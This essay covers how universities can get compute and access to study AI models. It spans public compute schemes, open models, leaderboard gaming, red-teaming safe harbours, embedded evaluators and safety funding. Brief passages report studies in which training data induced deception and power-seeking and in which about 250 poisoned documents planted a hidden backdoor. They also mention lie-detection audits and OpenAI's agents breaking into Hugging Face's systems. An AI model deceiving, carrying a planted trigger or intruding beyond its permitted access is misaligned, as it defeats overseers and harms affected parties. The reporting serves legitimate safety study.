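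ACCESS's *CloudBank* describes a service through which NAIRR can also send money to companies, by awarding researchers dollars to spend with Amazon, Google, IBM or Microsoft. Donations give companies some influence over research. Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change, and OpenAI offered up to \$1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. These are worthwhile subjects, but the companies chose them. Every supplier also has a representative on the committee that matches projects with resources. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the companies. This is a sensible protection for anyone planning to criticise a supplier, but it means giving up that supplier's resources.

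Publicly owned systems still depend on chipmakers. All five of NAIRR's newest public GPU systems use Nvidia chips, and so does Isambard-AI. NSF also lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell among the companies that intend to support the regional hubs. AI Now and Data & Society were too pessimistic about who could run the machines, but they were right that building them would still bring business to a few large firms.

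### Britain and Europe

Britain's AI Research Resource started with Isambard-AI and Dawn, a machine in Cambridge with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Public compute in Britain has depended heavily on each government's budget. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including £800 million for a machine in Edinburgh that would have been the country's first exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. In June 2025 it promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer there. It has also committed £1 billion to expanding public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI's GPU count would be about 109,000, and xAI was already using a cluster of 100,000 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The chips of 2030 will be much faster, however.

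Priority now goes to the government's chosen sciences, which in the *AI open access call* were materials, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. An academic with a new learning algorithm could apply under the last of these, but one studying why large networks learn as they do had a less obvious place. Companies compete for the same machine, and start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to a million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Eight awards of that size would equal the open call's whole budget. The government can also pause any project to make room for urgent national needs.

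The call used partial randomisation to choose among proposals that reviewers had rated as strong. This could give studies of the compute divide something close to the lottery they have lacked, if the government records what winners and losers from the same tier went on to study.

CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories that Holger Hoos of the AAAI panel helped to found in 2018, has long proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The European Union has separate programmes for AI in science and for large-scale compute. In November 2025, the European Commission launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a network meant to pool researchers, data and compute for AI in science. The Commission also proposed AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called that partnership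 with industry "akin to a CERN for AI", so the phrase now refers to rather different plans.

Shared public compute is only partly comparable to CERN, where thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions, so one very expensive machine serves them all. A single training run can be shared in a similar way if everyone gets the resulting model together with the data and code that produced it, but a GPU cluster divided among 900 unrelated projects has little in common with CERN.

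### Pooling effort on one open model

A few nonprofit and public projects already work this way. They release fully open models, with weights, training data and code, whereas most companies that release weights keep the training data secret. The table shows compute estimates for three of these open models, calculated with the usual formula, and includes two company models for comparison. The last column assumes that each of Isambard-AI's chips would work as fast as Meta's did on Llama 3.1. Epoch AI estimated the operation count for Grok 4.

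| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B (2023) | EleutherAI, nonprofit | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 × 10^22 | 3 hours |
| OLMo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2, nonprofit | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 week |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 weeks |
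| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | xAI | 3 trillion | not published | about 5 × 10^26 | 8.5 years |

Apertus, the largest of the three open models, used about a sixth of the compute of a company model released a year earlier, and roughly an eightieth of Grok 4's. The Task Force's goal of a trillion-parameter model also looks distant. Training a conventional network of that size on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Apertus used, would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half.

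ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus on a public machine, Alps, using up to 4,096 GPUs at once. They included text in more than 1,000 languages and removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even pages collected before the opt-out. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, has more outside funding for its OLMo models. In August 2025 NSF announced \$75 million and Nvidia \$77 million for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. NSF's share is more than twice its award for NAIRR's operations centre. Even America's main effort to build an open alternative, however, relies on a company, Nvidia, for about half of this funding.

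Pythia was tiny by current standards, but it may be the best argument for such projects. EleutherAI trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order and saved each one at 154 points during training. This let its researchers test whether a model was more likely to memorise passages it saw early or late, and they found that the order made little difference. They also retrained models with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones towards the end of the run, which reduced gender bias. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners addressed a different bottleneck, training data, by releasing the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Ai2 has built a tool that finds passages in OLMo's training data that match what the model writes, which nobody outside the developer can do with a model whose data is secret.

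Researchers studying how a finished model behaves will often do better with a company's downloadable model than with a fully open one, because the company's model is stronger and the company has already paid to train it. Fully open projects are worth their cost mainly when a researcher needs to know or change what went into the training.

Experiments on Isambard-AI show why that can matter. Geodesic Research, working with the UK AI Security Institute, trained language models from scratch on data that included invented stories, news and articles about AI. The University of Bristol reports that bad role models in the text led to more deception and power-seeking, while good ones reduced both, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. In another study, the AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden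 vulnerability in models of widely different sizes. Researchers had expected larger models to need proportionally more. Because Anthropic took part, the study doesn't show what academics could have managed without a company's help, but it didn't require a frontier model.

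## Should universities study and test the models that companies build?

Universities that can't train a frontier model may still be able to test one. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, and a test involves far fewer tokens. Suppose a researcher puts 10,000 questions to Llama 3.1 405B, and each question and its answer come to 2,000 tokens. The compute needed is

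2 × 405 billion × 20 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 operations

This is less than one two-millionth of the compute Meta used to train the model. Testing AI agents takes more compute because they can use millions of tokens on one task. But even a thousand attempts of ten million tokens each would take only about 1/4,700 of the training compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues want public compute schemes to support work that companies are likely to neglect, including scrutiny of large models, safety, and interpretability, which is the study of how a trained model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Academics also have no product to defend, although many take company money. The AAAI panel left open whether safety research requires much larger academic compute budgets. Most testing probably doesn't, and access to the models is the harder problem.

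### Correcting a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena became the standard public ranking of language models after its launch in 2023. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers convert the votes into scores R, on a scale where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the organisers had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the best of many scores is too high on average even if the versions are equally good. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten raised the score by about 100 points.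 Versions also differ in real quality, and picking the best one is ordinary product development, but most developers didn't have the same opportunity, and readers of the ranking didn't know about the private testing.

The contests also give developers users' requests, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from similar requests. A high rank could therefore partly reflect training on the kind of question used in the Arena.

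None of this required a frontier training run, but most of the authors had a stake in the ranking. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they started looking into it after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. The other five were at universities or Ai2. Most of the voting records were public, so others can check the analysis. Academics also helped create the flawed ranking, since the Arena began as an academic project.

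### What outside testers need

A chat window is enough for some tests, but Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* why it is often inadequate. Researchers can't repeat an experiment if the developer changes or withdraws the model, so they need continued access to a fixed version. They often need the model's logits (the scores it gives to each possible next token). They also often need the base model from before safety training, to see what that training changed. If a closed system refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it.

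Testers also risk losing their accounts. Leading companies' terms of service prohibit many of the tests that would reveal sensitive flaws, and companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues think this pushes people towards safer and less important questions. They ask companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if researchers follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. They also ask for a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts either by letting universities or nonprofits vouch for them or by providing a transparent appeals process.

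These concessions would be easy to make, and vouching would address the worry that people with bad intentions could call themselves researchers. But the concessions would protect only the access researchers already have. A follow-up by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), borrows further from software security by proposing standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected.

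Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the depth of access an auditor needs depends on the test. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internals it could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. But deeper access was decisive for detecting a developer that passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another.

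They also tested lie detection on four language models of 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Most of the improvement came from letting the auditor see just one hidden layer (an internal stage of the model's computation). More access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie, but a larger auditor did. Universities could therefore make up for limited access in some audits by asking for more queries, which companies may be more willing to grant. But the fairness and manipulation experiments used tiny models with artificial data, so the rate at which queries can replace access may be different for real systems.

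### Who gets inside the companies?

Companies began to offer much deeper access in autumn 2026, but so far not to universities. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit, and names SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

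The access has come with restrictions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot appeared much more limited than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

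METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was narrower. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

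Such terms suit universities badly because doctoral students need to publish, and other scientists need enough detail to repeat their work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators to have full editorial control, which would help. It also asks that they have no other significant commercial business with the companies. A university with large company contracts might fail that condition.

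Government institutes have access that universities lack. Most outsiders can often only send requests and read replies, at the developer's discretion, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as examples of bodies with deeper access before release. A national infrastructure for AI evaluation, modelled on NAIRR, could extend this access to academics by having a public body negotiate it for everyone. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution suggested such an infrastructure at a panel described in *Shaping the Future of AI's Impact on Society* (Griffin, 2026). However, companies might offer less access if more people were going to use it.

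American lawmakers have so far concentrated on professional auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a California law that lets organisations qualify as official verifiers but does not require developers to hire one. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits focused on catastrophic risks. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI includes requirements for external access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes levels of access to match them. A university could become an auditor under some of these schemes, but a compliance check with a deadline leaves little room for research.

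Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations and have an interest in a bigger market for evaluations, but their criticism points to an opening for academics. They argue that most of the new rules concern the frontier model, while everyday harms depend on how people use it. The same model may need no outside check for drafting emails but need one for screening job applicants. A university could study the hiring system with an employer's cooperation, without an office inside OpenAI. The university would still lack some of the developer's information, as the employer usually does.

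### Studying models from the inside

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's activations as well as its answers. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces and passes to the next as the model processes text. Researchers read them to find out what the model represents, and change them to find out which ones affect the answer. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely allow either, so most outside researchers work on open-weight models.

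Even a model that is free to download can be too big to run. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so loading it requires at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) compared the models studied in 184 interpretability papers by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%. About 61% of the papers since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40%, although much stronger open-weight models were available.

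The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led from Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models for researchers to share. Researchers access the models through NNsight, a free programming library.

1. On an ordinary computer, the researcher writes a few lines of Python that name a model, a prompt, the activations of interest and any changes to make to them.
2. NNsight does not run these instructions immediately. It records them as an "intervention graph", a map of which values to take from the model, what to do with them and where to put the results. The map can't contain loops, so a change can't depend on a value that the model computes only after it.
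3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded and, if necessary, split across many GPUs.
4. NDIF runs the prompt through the model. At each chosen point it copies out the activations or replaces them, and the rest of the model continues from the altered numbers.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

On a conventional shared cluster, each group would have to load its own copy of the model and manage the GPUs. NDIF lets many users share one copy, so a group that needs a large model for ten minutes doesn't have to pay for it all day. The same small program could also run on another group's models, which makes experiments easier to repeat.

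Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three of the 14,336 neurons in a middle layer to 10. The model's prediction changed from "truth" to "lie". Because they changed nothing else, this is good evidence that the three neurons can cause the reversal in that sentence, but it doesn't show that these neurons handle truth or negation in general. A model this small also fits on a single GPU, so the example is better evidence that the tool works than that NDIF has made new discoveries possible.

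The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so studying them can miss behaviour that appears only in the newest systems or that comes from a company's secret safety training. But the survey of papers suggests that academics were much further behind the best open models than those models were behind the closed ones. Better hosting would narrow the gap between academics and the best open models without any company's permission. A mechanism found in several developers' models is also more likely to be general than one found in a single company's.

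Companies also do this research, often with larger teams and access to their own unreleased models. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, contrary to the standard view that neurons mix them. A month earlier, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire had estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Academics would waste effort racing to publish the same result first, but they can usefully check whether it holds in other models. Any university can test Cammarata's estimate because the model is open, but academics can't test Anthropic's findings about Claude without Claude's weights.

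### Who pays for safety research?

Several funders now steer academics towards AI safety. The largest recent programme for which funders have published detailed results is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about 60 projects (roughly 7.5%) won funding. Individual grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

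The philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Schmidt Sciences (founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt) have run their own programmes. The table compares a major round from each with an earlier NSF scheme.

| Programme | Money | Topics | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round (2025–26) | £27 million | Alignment, across many disciplines | £5 million in Amazon cloud credits at launch |
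| Coefficient Giving's technical safety call (2025) | About \$40 million planned | 21 areas, including interpretability and attacks on models | Grants could pay for it |
| Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science programme (2025) | \$10 million | The science of testing and understanding safety | Support from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023–24) | \$20 million | Systems with strong evidence of safety | Offered separately, through NAIRR |

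The cloud credits reported in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) are modest. At \$1.30 to the pound and \$4 per GPU-hour, they would buy about 1.6 million GPU-hours, enough for each of 60 projects to run three GPUs for a year. That would pay for a lot of testing and interpretability work, but very little pretraining of large models.

A few funders with similar views could narrow what academics study, and their programmes overlap. Open Philanthropy was a partner in NSF's scheme, and Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's total. The British institute therefore distributes money from companies whose models it tests. Applicants who plan to criticise OpenAI would have good reason to ask who chooses the projects, though the arrangement doesn't prove improper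 influence.

Supporters can reply that these funders pay for research that companies and ordinary grants neglect, and that the sums are too small to redirect computer science. At the same exchange rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about \$35 million, less than one well-funded American department spends on research in a year. This reply is good for computer science as a whole but weaker for alignment, where someone turned down by two of these funders may have few other places to apply. Funders could reduce the problem by setting aside money for proposals that reject their assumptions and by keeping company donors out of selection.

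### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Money and access won't be enough if the people with the relevant skills work outside universities. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter in Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with releasing the next model.

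Bengio concedes that company researchers have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. If the most cautious researchers leave, the companies may also become less careful. His argument is strongest for researchers whose warnings have little effect on decisions, and weaker for those who can still delay a release or fix a dangerous flaw.

Bengio doesn't direct them mainly to universities. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than \$200 million to its work, which is more than five times the Alignment Project's first round and goes to a single organisation. As with large world models, large safety projects may be easier to run outside a university, even when a professor leads them.

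Some researchers had already left AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR in September and argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.
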